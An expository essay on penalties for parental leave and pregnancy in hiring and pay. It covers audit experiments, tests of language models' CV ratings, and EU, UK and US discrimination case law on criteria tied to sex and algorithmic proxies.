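Part-time work is a clearer case of employers judging the same work history differently for men and women. *For men, working part-time can reduce the chances of getting a new job as much as unemployment does* (Work in Progress, 2016) describes a field experiment in which employers called back 10.4% of men with full-time jobs but only 4.8% of men with part-time jobs, about the same as the rate for unemployed men (4.2%). Women faced no penalty for working part-time rather than full-time.

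One explanation is that employers dislike men who depart from the traditional role of breadwinner. Another is that a year of leave is more informative about a father because so few fathers take it. Suppose an employer believes that 10% of parents will often put family before work. If all such mothers and 90% of other mothers take a year of leave, taking it raises the employer's estimate for a mother only from 10% to 11%. If 20% of such fathers and only 1% of other fathers take a year, the estimate for a father who does so rises from 10% to 69%.

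Schmieder and colleagues expect inferences of this kind to affect mothers and fathers equally, since both signal that they care about family. In the example, however, the employer draws very different conclusions from identical CVs. A 2-by-2 experiment can detect the resulting unequal treatment, but it cannot show whether the treatment comes from such an inference or from disapproval, or whether the employer's beliefs are accurate.

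Experiments that ask people for their impressions can help with the explanation. *The influence of gender and duration of parental leave* (Weber, Reißner and Hutmacher, 2026) reports two German experiments that varied gender and compared two months of leave with twelve. Neither the 150 participants in the first nor the 289 in the second considered the long-leave applicants less suited to the job. In the first experiment, a short leave made mothers seem slightly less warm, and in the second, a long leave made fathers seem slightly warmer. The first experiment used volunteers recruited through social media, four fifths of whom had no children, and real recruiters may react differently.

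A penalty that affects few applicants also has little effect on averages. About 39% of German fathers of children born in 2016 took leave, and about 5% of fathers who take leave choose twelve months, so roughly 2% of all fathers take that long. If a penalty lowers their chance of an interview by 5 percentage points, the average for all fathers falls by only 0.1 points. The penalty may still influence the other 98%, because fear of such penalties is one reason fathers give for taking short leaves.

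### Language models in 2023

The team behind the 211 applications had earlier tested ChatGPT in *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* (Frermann, Njoto and colleagues, 2023). They asked it to rate how qualified each applicant was from 0 to 100, for six occupations and 30 times per CV. Changing a man's name to a woman's made no difference. Adding a gap for parental leave lowered the rating in every occupation, for both mothers and fathers.

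This matches the pattern in the 2-by-2 example, and Frermann and colleagues point out that it would disadvantage women because women's CVs contain such gaps more often than men's. But the applicants without a gap in their study were not parents, so the lower ratings may be partly a response to parenthood. The 30 repetitions average out the randomness in ChatGPT's answers to one CV, but we can't tell from them whether it would treat other CVs the same way.

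Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used 334 real CVs from information technology, teaching and construction. They added a statement to some CVs that the applicant had spent the past two years on maternity or paternity leave with two children. Others included a statement that the applicant was pregnant, or supported the Democratic or the Republican Party. They then asked each language model to answer yes or no when asked if a CV was appropriate for a job category.

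Names that suggested a gender or race had no detectable effect. The table shows how many percentage points the statements changed the share of suitable CVs that each model accepted. The figures are for information technology, teaching and construction, in that order. The last column compares supporters of the two parties.

| Model | Maternity leave | Pregnancy | Political party |
|---|---|---|---|
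| Claude | 5.8 / 6.4 / 15.2 | 27.9 / 30.4 / 44.6 | 47.1 / 38.7 / 33.9 |
| Claude 2 | 17.1 / 13.5 / 6.0 | 25.8 / 24.5 / 11.4 | 6.6 / 6.5 / 8.2 |
| Bard | 0.4 / 3.8 / 5.6 | 2.0 / 2.7 / 0.2 | 1.6 / 7.4 / 1.5 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1.8 / 5.8 / 5.3 | 0.5 / 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.4 / 3.9 / 6.5 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.4 / 2.0 / 1.8 | 0.8 / 2.0 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 1.0 / 0.9 |

The first version of Claude rejected more women who mentioned leave or pregnancy, and it favoured Democrats. For GPT-3.5, the only significant gap among suitable CVs was 30 points in favour of Democrats who applied to teach.

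However, a gap is not always a penalty. Mentioning pregnancy changed GPT-3.5's share of "yes" answers by 23 to 32 percentage points, almost entirely for CVs that did not suit the job. GPT-3.5 was right about 94% of the time overall, so it can't have been accepting many unsuitable CVs to begin with, and mentioning pregnancy must have made it accept more of them.

Small changes to the test had large effects on Claude. Moving the statements elsewhere in the CV reduced the gap in construction from 45 to 28 points for pregnancy and from 15 to 8 for maternity leave. Telling Claude that the employer offered equal opportunities reduced the pregnancy gap in construction to 4 points, but the maternity leave gap was still 14. When the models first summarised each CV and then judged the summary, the only significant gap left was Claude's for pregnant teachers.

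Some of the effect may come from the disclosure itself, since few applicants would write such sentences. Veldanda and colleagues used a method that highlights words a model is more likely to produce after the statement is added. With this method, one output from Alpaca, a smaller model, stated that mentioning maternity leave was "not relevant to the job and could be seen as a liability".

*Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (NYU Tandon, 2023) reports that paternity leave also affected the models' answers, most often Claude's, so the title is misleading if it suggests that fathers were unaffected. The effect of pregnancy cannot be compared between women and men because pregnancy has no male equivalent.

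### Newer models

Language models have changed so much since 2023 that these results are mainly of historical interest. Even the effect of a name has changed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), 13 models judged 48,048 pairs of applicants who differed only in gender. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points. Of the 12 later models, ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no significant gap.

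Which gender the models favor also depends on what they are asked to do. In Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), 22 models choosing between two CVs picked the one with a woman's name 56.9% of the time, but the difference almost vanished when they scored each CV alone. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models gave salary estimates that were 1% to 3% higher for the men's versions. Part of that gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

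None of these three experiments varied leave, so they cannot show whether the leave penalties of 2023 have changed. An employer can test its own software by running all four versions of many CVs through it and asking for both scores and direct choices.

Asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for these experiments. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten recent models all leaned towards the view that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others, but a model could give that answer and still mark down a CV with a gap. The paper does not call this leaning a bias, because its authors knew of no published study establishing whether such candidates perform equally well once hired.

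## How discrimination law treats criteria tied to sex

An experiment can show that an employer penalises people for taking leave, but a court still has to decide whether this counts as penalising women. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) explains that in European Union law, an employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the criterion is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. An employer has almost no defence for direct discrimination outside narrow exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job.

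Courts have dealt with criteria tied to sex in three ways. They may treat such a criterion as equivalent to sex, or as a separate criterion that an employer or legislature is free to use. If it affects both sexes but mostly one, they may compare its effects on women and men and ask for a justification.

### Pregnancy without a male comparator

Elisabeth Dekker applied to be an instructor at a Dutch training centre for young adults and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee thought her the most suitable candidate, but the board refused to appoint her because of the cost. According to *Case C-177/88 Dekker*, a summary in the Estonian human rights guide Inimõiguste giid, the centre would have had to pay her benefits during her leave and could not have reclaimed them under the rules then in force.

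In Dekker (1990), the European Court of Justice ruled that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. Only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, so such a refusal is based on sex, and the employer's financial loss from hiring her could not justify it. All the candidates were women, so Dekker could not point to a man whom the employer had preferred, but the Court thought this made no difference.

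The constrained unawareness test would not have detected discrimination in Dekker's case, because she was pregnant and no man could have the same record. The Court relied instead on the constraint that anyone who is pregnant is a woman.

The European Court of Justice case *Carole Louise Webb v EMO Air Cargo (UK) Ltd* (1994) tested how far that reasoning goes. In 1987 EMO Air Cargo, a British firm with 16 employees, hired Webb to learn the job of a colleague who was about to take maternity leave, to cover for that colleague, and then to stay on. Two weeks after starting, Webb suspected that she was pregnant too, and the firm dismissed her.

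The British statute required comparing a woman with a man whose relevant circumstances were the same or not materially different. An industrial tribunal compared Webb with a man hired for the same purpose who announced an absence of similar length. It found that EMO would have dismissed him too, and rejected her claim. In November 1992 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also thought the right comparison was with "a hypothetical man who would also be unavailable at the critical time". It considered the reason for his absence irrelevant, according to the case digest *Webb v EMO Air Cargo (UK) Ltd (No 1)*. But the judges had to interpret the statute in line with European law, so they asked the European Court whether the dismissal was lawful.

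The European Court rejected the comparison, holding that pregnancy is not comparable with an illness, and still less with being unavailable for non-medical reasons. The Court did not dispute that EMO would have dismissed the man, but it considered this irrelevant. Every employer needs its employees to be available, so if unavailability could justify a dismissal, the protection of pregnant women would have no effect. The House of Lords ruled for Webb in 1995. By then the dispute had lasted eight years, as Morris (2017) notes in *Webb v EMO Air Cargo (UK) Ltd (No 2) [1995]*.

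The British judges described Webb as unavailable when needed, which allowed a comparison with a man who would also be unavailable, whereas the European judges described her as pregnant, which left her with no male counterpart. An employer can nearly always find a description broad enough to include some man whom it would have treated equally badly. Still, the British approach has some merit, because EMO had hired Webb for a task that she would have been unable to perform when required, and the European approach makes the employer bear the burden of her absence.

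The ruling in Webb's case concerned a permanent contract, and British judges wondered whether the same rule would apply to a temporary one. In 2001 the European Court applied it to a Danish woman whom a telephone company had hired for six months, even though she would miss a substantial part of the contract.

Once maternity leave is over, the Court again compares the woman's treatment with a man's. On the day it ruled for Dekker, it also decided that an illness caused by pregnancy but appearing after the leave is like any other illness. An employer may then dismiss a woman for a long absence if it would dismiss a sick man who was absent for as long.

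Women can also lose claims because they have no comparator. In *Gillespie* (1996), women in Northern Ireland's health service claimed full pay during maternity leave. The European Court held that a woman on maternity leave is in a special position and is not comparable with a man or a woman at work, so equal treatment did not entitle her to full pay. However, her maternity pay had to reflect any pay rise awarded in the meantime.

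Fathers have met the same obstacle. Madasar Ali's employer, Capita, gave mothers 14 weeks of maternity leave on full pay but gave him only two weeks on full pay after his daughter's birth. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in London held that he could not compare himself with a woman on maternity leave, because that leave is meant to protect her health after childbirth as well as to let her care for the baby. The court compared him instead with a woman on shared parental leave, whom Capita would have paid the same as him.

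### When another law supplies the link

A statute can tie a criterion to sex as firmly as biology ties pregnancy to sex. Mr and Mrs James were both 61 when they went swimming at a pool in Eastleigh, England. She got in free, but he had to pay 75 pence. The council, which meant only to help pensioners, gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men.

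The House of Lords decided for Mr James in 1990, by three votes to two. The case digest *Result Decides Discrimination not Motive* quotes the majority's view that "pensionable age" was "a convenient shorthand expression" for 60 for women and 65 for men. If the council had put those ages on a sign at the entrance, it would clearly have been treating men worse. The judges asked whether Mr James would have got in free but for his sex. He would have, so the council's good intentions were no defence.

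Frédéric Hay's case involved a similar link, between marital status and sexual orientation. His employer, the French bank Crédit agricole, gave staff a bonus and extra days off when they married. Hay entered a civil pact (PACS) with his male partner in 2007, when French law restricted marriage to different-sex couples, and the bank gave him neither benefit. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch*, French courts twice rejected his claim, reasoning that the bank had considered his marital status and not his sexual orientation.

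The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. Its press release, *Employees who enter into a civil partnership* (2013), describes the refusal as direct discrimination. The Court first had to decide whether a couple in a civil pact was comparable to a married one. According to Law and Pluralism's *Frédéric Hay v Crédit agricole mutuel de Charente-Maritime et des Deux-Sèvres*, it considered only the rights and duties relevant to these benefits, not whether French law treated the two as equivalent in general.

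The bank could point out that different-sex couples who entered civil pacts also went without the bonus. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, the Court considered this irrelevant because those couples could have married. The objection still matters because it shows that Hay's case has a different logical structure from Dekker's.

| Case | Does everyone who loses out belong to the protected group? | Does everyone in the protected group lose out? |
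|---|---|---|
| Dekker: refused because of pregnancy | Yes | No, most women are not pregnant |
| James: charged if below pension age, all swimmers | No, women under 60 also pay | No, men of 65 and over swim free |
| James: the same rule, swimmers aged 60 to 64 | Yes | Yes |
| Hay: no bonus without marriage | No, mixed-sex couples in a civil pact also lose out | Yes, same-sex couples cannot marry |

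British courts require "exact correspondence". Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, explain that this requires everyone who loses out to belong to the protected group, though not everyone in the group has to lose out. Dekker would satisfy this test. Mr James's case satisfies it only if the comparison is limited to people of his own age, and Hay does not satisfy it.

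Britain had a case much like Hay's, in which a hotel let double rooms only to married couples. In the UK Supreme Court's *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018), Lady Hale cited it as an example of direct discrimination because marriage was then "indissociable" from heterosexual orientation. She described the hotel as preferring married couples to civil partners. In that comparison, legal status corresponds exactly to sexual orientation, because British civil partnerships were then open only to same-sex couples. The exact correspondence disappears if the comparison includes the unmarried heterosexual couples whom the hotel also turned away.

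The *Ashers* case shows a limit of the argument. A Belfast bakery refused to make a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage" for a gay customer. The Supreme Court found no discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, because the bakery would have refused the same cake to anyone, and people of every orientation support gay marriage.

The European Court of Justice has sometimes accepted a looser link between a criterion and a protected attribute. In *WABE*, discussed by Weerts and colleagues, it ruled that an employer's ban on all visible religious and political symbols at work was not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous symbols could be, because some religions require believers to wear a head covering. Such a ban would also apply to an employee wearing a large political badge, so the people it affects do not all share a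 religion.

Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose a different test, under which discrimination is direct if the decision-maker regards the protected characteristic as a factor in favour of treating the person badly. On this view, Eastleigh's council would probably not have discriminated directly, since it did not count being a man against anyone. Dekker's employer could likewise say that it did not count her sex against her. Both cases would then depend on whether the treatment was justified, and an employer could at least argue that the cost of an absence was too high.

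### Pregnant women and nonpregnant persons

The US Supreme Court drew the opposite conclusion from the same one-way link between pregnancy and sex. California ran an insurance scheme, funded by workers' contributions, that replaced part of their wages when a disability kept them from working. It excluded normal pregnancy. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the Court held 6–3 that this exclusion was not a sex classification under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

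The Court's reason, given in a footnote, was that the scheme divided workers into "pregnant women and nonpregnant persons". Only women belong to the first group, but the second includes both sexes, so women shared in the benefits of the scheme. Unless excluding pregnancy was a pretext for harming women, California needed only a rational reason for it, and keeping the scheme affordable was enough. The dissenters pointed out that the scheme covered conditions that affect only men, such as prostate operations.

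In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Court applied this reasoning to Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids discrimination in employment. General Electric's sickness plan paid 60% of an employee's normal wages but excluded pregnancy. The Court decided, again by six votes to three, that the plan did not discriminate because of sex.

Both courts accepted that only women become pregnant. The European Court focused on the people who lose out, all of whom are women, while the American court focused on everyone else, a group that also includes many women. Formally, *Geduldig* rests on the fact that not all women are pregnant, but almost any rule that harms some women and no men also leaves other women unharmed. For example, a firm that dismissed only its female engineers could divide its staff into "female engineers" and "everyone else", and the second group would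 include women.

Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Gilbert*, disagreed with how the majority had divided the employees. He wrote that an insurance plan deals with future risks, so its real distinction is between people who face a risk of pregnancy and people who do not. That division matches the one between women and men much more closely than the majority's did. Kelly-Lyth notes the similarity between his opinion and the European Court's later reasoning in Dekker's case.

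Congress sided with the dissenters by passing the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978, which amended Title VII to define discrimination "because of sex" as including discrimination because of pregnancy, childbirth or related medical conditions. Employers must also treat women affected by pregnancy the same as other people who are "similar in their ability or inability to work".

The second part of the Act reintroduced the comparator. While Peggy Young, a driver for the delivery company UPS, was pregnant, her doctor told her not to lift more than 20 pounds. UPS gave lighter work to drivers who had been injured on the job, had a recognised disability or had lost their driving certification, but not to her. The company argued that it treated her like a driver injured at home. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an employee may challenge such a policy by showing that it places a significant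 burden on pregnant workers and that the employer's reasons are not strong enough to justify it. The Court rejected the idea that an employer may simply choose the least favoured group as the comparison, as well as Young's view that helping any other group obliges the employer to help pregnant women. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since 2023, makes the comparison unnecessary by requiring reasonable accommodations for pregnancy whatever the employer does for others.

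These statutes apply to employment and cannot change the Constitution, so *Geduldig* still governs constitutional challenges to legislation. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the Supreme Court cited it for the rule that regulating a medical procedure only one sex can undergo is not sex discrimination unless the regulation is a pretext for such discrimination.

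*United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) extended the reasoning beyond pregnancy. A Tennessee law prohibits doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel because their sex does not match their gender identity, but allows the same drugs for other conditions. The Court upheld the law 6–3, holding that it classifies patients by age and by the medical use of the drug. The majority used the argument from *Geduldig* to answer the objection that the law singles out transgender people. It reasoned that although only transgender minors seek the prohibited treatments, the minors who may still receive the drugs for other conditions include transgender minors.

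Justice Sotomayor's dissent argued that no one could apply the law without considering sex. A boy may take testosterone to develop a more typically male body, she argued, but a child whose sex is female may not take it for the same purpose. The majority answered that the two children have different diagnoses, so changing the child's sex alone would not change what the law permits. As in the dispute about Webb, whether the two children are alike depends on whether one describes the treatment by its general purpose or by the diagnosis.

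### Criteria that mostly affect one sex

Parental leave open to both parents fits neither of these approaches well. Some men take it, so it is not equivalent to sex, but a rule that penalises taking it may still affect mostly women. In such cases, European courts ask whether the criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer has an objective justification.

The leading case on parental leave is *Praxair* (2019). Praxair made a French sales assistant redundant while she was on part-time parental leave, working a fifth fewer hours than usual. It calculated her severance pay and redeployment leave allowance partly from her reduced salary, although her normal contract was for full-time work.

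The European Court ruled in her favour on two grounds, each of which applied to both payments. The first was the EU's rules on parental leave, which preserve the rights that a worker has acquired, or is acquiring, on the date the leave starts. These rules protect fathers and mothers alike, so the Court did not need to compare them. The second was the right to equal pay, which did require a comparison. The French court had reported that women made up 96% of workers taking parental leave in France. Since the rule mainly reduced women's payments and the French government had offered no objective reason for it unrelated to sex, the Court found it incompatible with equal pay.

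The number in that comparison reflects who takes leave, not how the company treats the women and men who take it. A father on part-time leave would have had the same reduction. In the causal terms used earlier, the Court required the employer to justify the effect of sex that runs through leave.

US constitutional law treats a sex-neutral criterion as sex discrimination only if the government adopted it at least partly because of its effect on one sex. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a state law that gave veterans absolute preference for civil service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court upheld the law because it found that the legislature had acted "in spite of" the effect on women, not "because of" it.

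Title VII covers unintended effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not require a school diploma or a test score that disproportionately excludes Black workers unless the requirement is related to the job. Congress wrote this doctrine, known as disparate impact, into the statute in 1991. An employee must identify a practice that causes a disparity, for example between women and men. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the employee can still win by proposing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

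In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, such liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race and sex to avoid lawsuits. Civil rights groups replied that many discriminatory practices would otherwise go undetected, since few employers record a discriminatory motive. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates Title VII complaints, then gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, but those rules concern race and national origin, not sex.

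An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so employees can still sue their employers under the 1991 provisions, but without an agency to investigate for them. This is a serious loss because these claims depend on statistics about the whole workforce, which employers hold and a single employee cannot easily obtain. A woman who loses a bonus because of leave may therefore find it easier to argue that her employer penalised childbirth itself.

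### A Spanish pension supplement for mothers

A legislature can also use sex as a stand-in for the effects of childcare. To narrow the gap between men's and women's pensions, Spain pays a supplement to women who draw a contributory retirement pension and have had at least one child. From 2021 men could receive it too, but unlike mothers, they had to show that the birth or adoption had interrupted or affected their careers. For children born since 1995, for instance, a father's earnings for social security purposes had to have fallen by more than 15% in the two years after the birth.

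Two fathers challenged Spain's refusal to give them a payment that it made to mothers. *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Sala Décima)* (2025), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in the joined cases *Melbán* and *Sergamo*, held that the extra conditions for men were direct discrimination on grounds of sex. Fathers who bring up children can suffer the same career damage as mothers, so the two are in comparable situations. EU law lets states compensate people for bringing up children, but Spain paid mothers whether or not they had interrupted their work.

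The Court of Justice of the European Union also rejected the defence that the supplement was positive action, a measure that favours a disadvantaged group to achieve equality in practice, because a payment at retirement does nothing about the obstacles women face during their careers. The Court had used much the same reasoning in 2019 to strike down an earlier Spanish supplement reserved for mothers of two or more children. Its *Gender equality at work* describes that supplement as recognising the mothers' demographic contribution.

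The case for the Spanish rule is that its generalisation is largely true. Mothers take most leave and do most part-time work, and the pension gap reflects decades when this division was even more unequal. Recorded career breaks also understate the loss, because they leave out promotions that mothers never got. In *El Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea declara que el complemento …* (2025), the trade union CCOO regretted the judgment and called for alternative measures and a change to the EU directive.

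On the other hand, a father who left work for three years has lost as much as a mother who did the same, and a mother who never stopped working may have lost little. Rules that assume mothers do the caring may also help keep them in that role. *Maïstrellis* (2015) concerned a Greek law that gave male civil servants paid parental leave only if their wives worked. According to *Gender equality at work*, the Court found that such a rule keeps women in the primary caring role and men in a subsidiary one.

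The judgment could make some mothers worse off. Only the parent with the lower pension may receive the supplement for a child. The Court therefore allowed Spain to withdraw it from a mother if the father qualifies and his pension is lower than hers.

Dekker's employer acted on her pregnancy, which meant with certainty that she was a woman. Spain's inference ran the other way, from sex and parenthood to a damaged career, which follows only with some probability. Spain did not need to guess, because it could have asked mothers about their careers as it asked fathers.

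### Pregnancy and the meaning of "sex"

The judges in all these cases took the meaning of "woman" for granted. In *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the court had to decide what the word meant, and it used the link with pregnancy as evidence.

A 2018 Scottish law set a target for women to make up half the non-executive members of public boards. Official guidance counted a trans woman as a woman if she had a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal sex. For Women Scotland, a campaign group, argued that "woman" in the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main discrimination statute, refers only to biological sex. The Scottish courts upheld the guidance, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the group.

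The Court relied partly on the Equality Act's pregnancy provisions, which protect "a woman" from unfavourable treatment because of pregnancy or maternity leave. If a certificate changed a person's sex for the purposes of the Act, a trans man with a certificate who became pregnant would be a man, and these provisions would not protect him. The Court reasoned that Parliament cannot have intended this, so "woman" in these provisions must mean a biological woman. It then concluded that the word has the same meaning throughout the Act, because a statute that employers and the public have to apply should be clear and consistent.

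The Scottish ministers relied on the Gender Recognition Act 2004, under which a certificate changes a person's gender "for all purposes" unless another law provides otherwise. They accepted that pregnant trans men need protection, but argued that the pregnancy provisions could refer to biology while other provisions followed the certificate, as the Scottish appeal court had thought. Critics add that the judgment leaves the certificate with much less effect than Parliament seemed to promise in 2004.

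The constraint "anyone who is pregnant is a woman" is true by definition if "woman" refers to biological sex. If it refers to legal sex, the constraint has exceptions, though very few. The Supreme Court preferred the biological reading, under which the constraint always holds. The ministers could avoid the exceptions too, but only by giving "woman" two meanings. Trans people are still protected under the judgment because gender reassignment is a separate protected characteristic. A trans woman can also claim sex discrimination if an employer treats her badly because it believes she is a biological woman.

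An auditor in Britain has to note which meaning of "sex" a personnel file uses. A record that lists a pregnant trans man as male is not a data error, and the Equality Act protects him as a woman.

### The leave penalty in court

The firm with 200 employees denies its bonus to anyone who took the three-month leave that only women may take, so ten women lose the bonus. Each way of treating the criterion leads to a different result.

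| How a court treats "took the leave" | What it asks | Result for the ten women |
|---|---|---|
| As sex under another name | Can only women take the leave? | They win, and the firm has almost no defence |
| As separate from sex | Is the rule a pretext for harming women? | They lose without proof of a pretext, because 90 other women got the bonus |
| As a neutral rule with unequal effects | Does it disadvantage women, and is it justified? | They show that 10% of women and no men lose out, and the firm must justify the rule |

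The first two rows resemble the split between Sonna and Grastien, who would call the penalty biased, and Cooper and Bousdira, who would call it universally fair. Unlike those definitions, a court can also distinguish a penalty from a benefit. The British statute in Webb's case required courts to ignore special treatment given to women in connection with pregnancy or childbirth, so a man could not have used it to challenge a bonus that made up for maternity leave. But after *Melbán*, a bonus for every mother, including those who took no leave, would be hard to defend in the EU.

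If the legislature opens the leave to men and two of them take it, the people who lose the bonus are no longer all women. The criterion no longer corresponds exactly to sex, so under the British test the case changes from direct to indirect discrimination. The firm can now try to justify its rule merely because two men have also lost money.

The kind of leave and the purpose of the bonus also matter. In *Lewen v Denda* (1999), a German employer refused a Christmas bonus to a woman on parental leave. The European Court held that if the bonus was pay for work done during the year, the employer could reduce it in proportion to the parental leave but could not withhold it entirely. Nor could it deduct anything for the weeks around the birth when the law forbade her to work. But if the only condition was being in active employment when the bonus was paid, the employer could refuse it. So if a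 bonus rewards the year's work, a firm probably could not refuse all of it to an employee who worked for nine months and was away for three.

The law can also protect leave itself, without any need to connect it with sex. The 2019 EU directive that reserves leave for each parent also requires member states to prohibit treating workers less favourably because they applied for leave or took it. A father who loses his bonus for taking leave can rely on this protection as easily as a mother can. This in effect makes leave a protected attribute, as Cooper and Bousdira suggested for maternity leave.

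The United States has a weaker rule of this kind. The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 gives many employees, women and men, up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave, and employers may not penalize them for taking it. Under the Act's regulations, an employer may still refuse a bonus that depends on a goal such as hours worked or products sold if the employee missed the goal because of the leave, provided it treats other kinds of absence the same way. The employee's claim to the bonus therefore depends on how the employer treats a colleague who was away for three months for a reason the Act does not cover, a comparison that the European Court refused to make for Webb.

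### When a program's proxy is direct discrimination

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination in European and British law, and that concentrating on indirect discrimination is both undesirable and legally mistaken. Most lawyers have assumed that biased software falls under the law of indirect discrimination, because a program without a gender column seems to apply neutral criteria. If the paper is right, a company that uses a program biased in one of these ways cannot defend it by showing that its predictions are accurate.

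Kelly-Lyth distinguishes two kinds of direct discrimination. A criterion is inherently discriminatory if it is inseparable from a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex. If a program gives a CV a lower score for naming a girls' school instead of a boys' school, using the program is direct discrimination, in her view, even if nobody intended it. Discrimination is subjective if a protected characteristic influences the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. She and her co-authors argue that a program can also reproduce subjective discrimination, by learning to favour the traits of a group that biased managers favoured in the past.

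Weerts and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the earlier paper, turn the idea of inherent discrimination into two questions. The first, proxy capacity, is whether the program's inputs contain a criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. The second, proxy use, is whether the program applied that criterion in a way that led to worse treatment. For example, a set of photographs can reveal skin colour, but a program trained on them may not use it.

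They think a "but for" test best fits the courts' decisions on proxy capacity. A pregnant woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, and Mr James would have reached pension age but for his sex. A probable link, such as that between part-time work and being a woman, falls under indirect discrimination. But the courts have not settled how strong a link must be. Kelly-Lyth cites the legal scholars Gerards and Xenidis, who point out that the European Court has never decided whether an overlap of 80% or 90% would be enough.

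Weerts and colleagues show how to search the Adult census records for proxies. They measure how much knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The family relationship column scores only 0.271 for predicting sex, even though two of its values, "husband" and "wife", identify a person's sex almost without exception. The other values are much less informative, so an auditor has to check each value separately.

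Statistics can also suggest a proxy that a court would reject. All 23 people in the data who were born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but that is a very small sample, and the European Court has held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. The link between "husband" and sex has a clear explanation as well as statistical support, since the same person would be called a wife but for his sex.

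Several attributes that are harmless individually can together form a proxy. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that used to admit only boys and later became mixed. Attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex, but former pupils above a certain age are all men. At the company with the home-working rule, part-time work combined with both kinds of leave is a similar proxy. A program that used this combination to refuse home working could be directly discriminatory, even though it never reads the gender column. It is uncertain how complicated a combination the courts would accept as a proxy.

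On Weerts and colleagues' reading, proxy use requires that the proxy had a significant influence on the outcome, though it need not have been the main cause. They cite a British case in which a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her if she had not been a woman, but she lost because the reason was the breakup and her sex was only part of the background. For a program, one can test for the proxy's influence by changing the proxy and seeing whether the score changes.

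A program that passes both tests may still discriminate unlawfully, and Weerts and colleagues offer the tests only as a way to find warning signs. Subjective discrimination is harder to detect because there is no single criterion to examine. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of a program that gives employees higher scores for speaking slowly and using active verbs. These habits may help sell the firm's products, but if they predict sales only because clients prefer dealing with men, the program is in effect predicting who is a man. An employer may not treat women worse to please its clients.

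She also sees an advantage in software, because lawyers can examine the data from which a program learned, whereas managers can invent reasons for a decision afterwards. At the firm with the ten-point gap, those data would include the case-by-case decisions of managers who paid men more often than women even when neither had taken leave.

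## Why it can be wrong to penalise a trait linked to gender

A court can rule on a leave penalty without explaining why the penalty would be wrong if no law prohibited it. Hardt and Recht (2021) raise that question in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, with an imaginary company that knows exactly how many hours each job applicant would work over the next five years. The company considers hours a reasonable measure of productivity and hires everyone who would work more than a certain number.

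Suppose a full-time year is 1,600 hours and the company requires 7,500 hours over the five years. An applicant who would take no leave would work 8,000 hours and be hired. One who would take a year of parental leave would work 6,400 hours and be rejected. The rule correctly sorts applicants by the hours they would work and doesn't use their gender, but in most countries it would turn away many more women than men.

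Hardt and Recht consider parental leave "morally irrelevant" to this decision because the company offers it as a benefit. They have a point, since a company that hires only people who won't use a benefit is hardly offering it. But companies also offer unpaid sabbaticals, and few people would object if a salesperson who spent three months sailing got a smaller bonus. The argument is also weaker for a company that grants leave only because the law requires it. There must be some other reason why penalising someone for parental leave is different from penalising them for a sabbatical.

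### Changing the employer's goal

In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) think the fault lies in such a company's goal. In their example, an employer wants as many satisfied customers as possible, which it measures as quality of work multiplied by hours worked. Parental leave is the protected attribute. Even if the employer already knew how good each applicant's work would be, it would gain by also knowing who would take leave.

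They call a goal unfair if the protected attribute would still be worth knowing once the employer knew the "essential features". These are facts that an employer may legitimately use even if they correlate with the protected attribute. In this example, quality is an essential feature and hours are not.

The definition catches a case that counterfactual fairness misses, in which a rule uses the age and gender on an application to predict who will take leave. Future leave cannot influence an application already written, so any rule that uses only applications is counterfactually fair with respect to leave.

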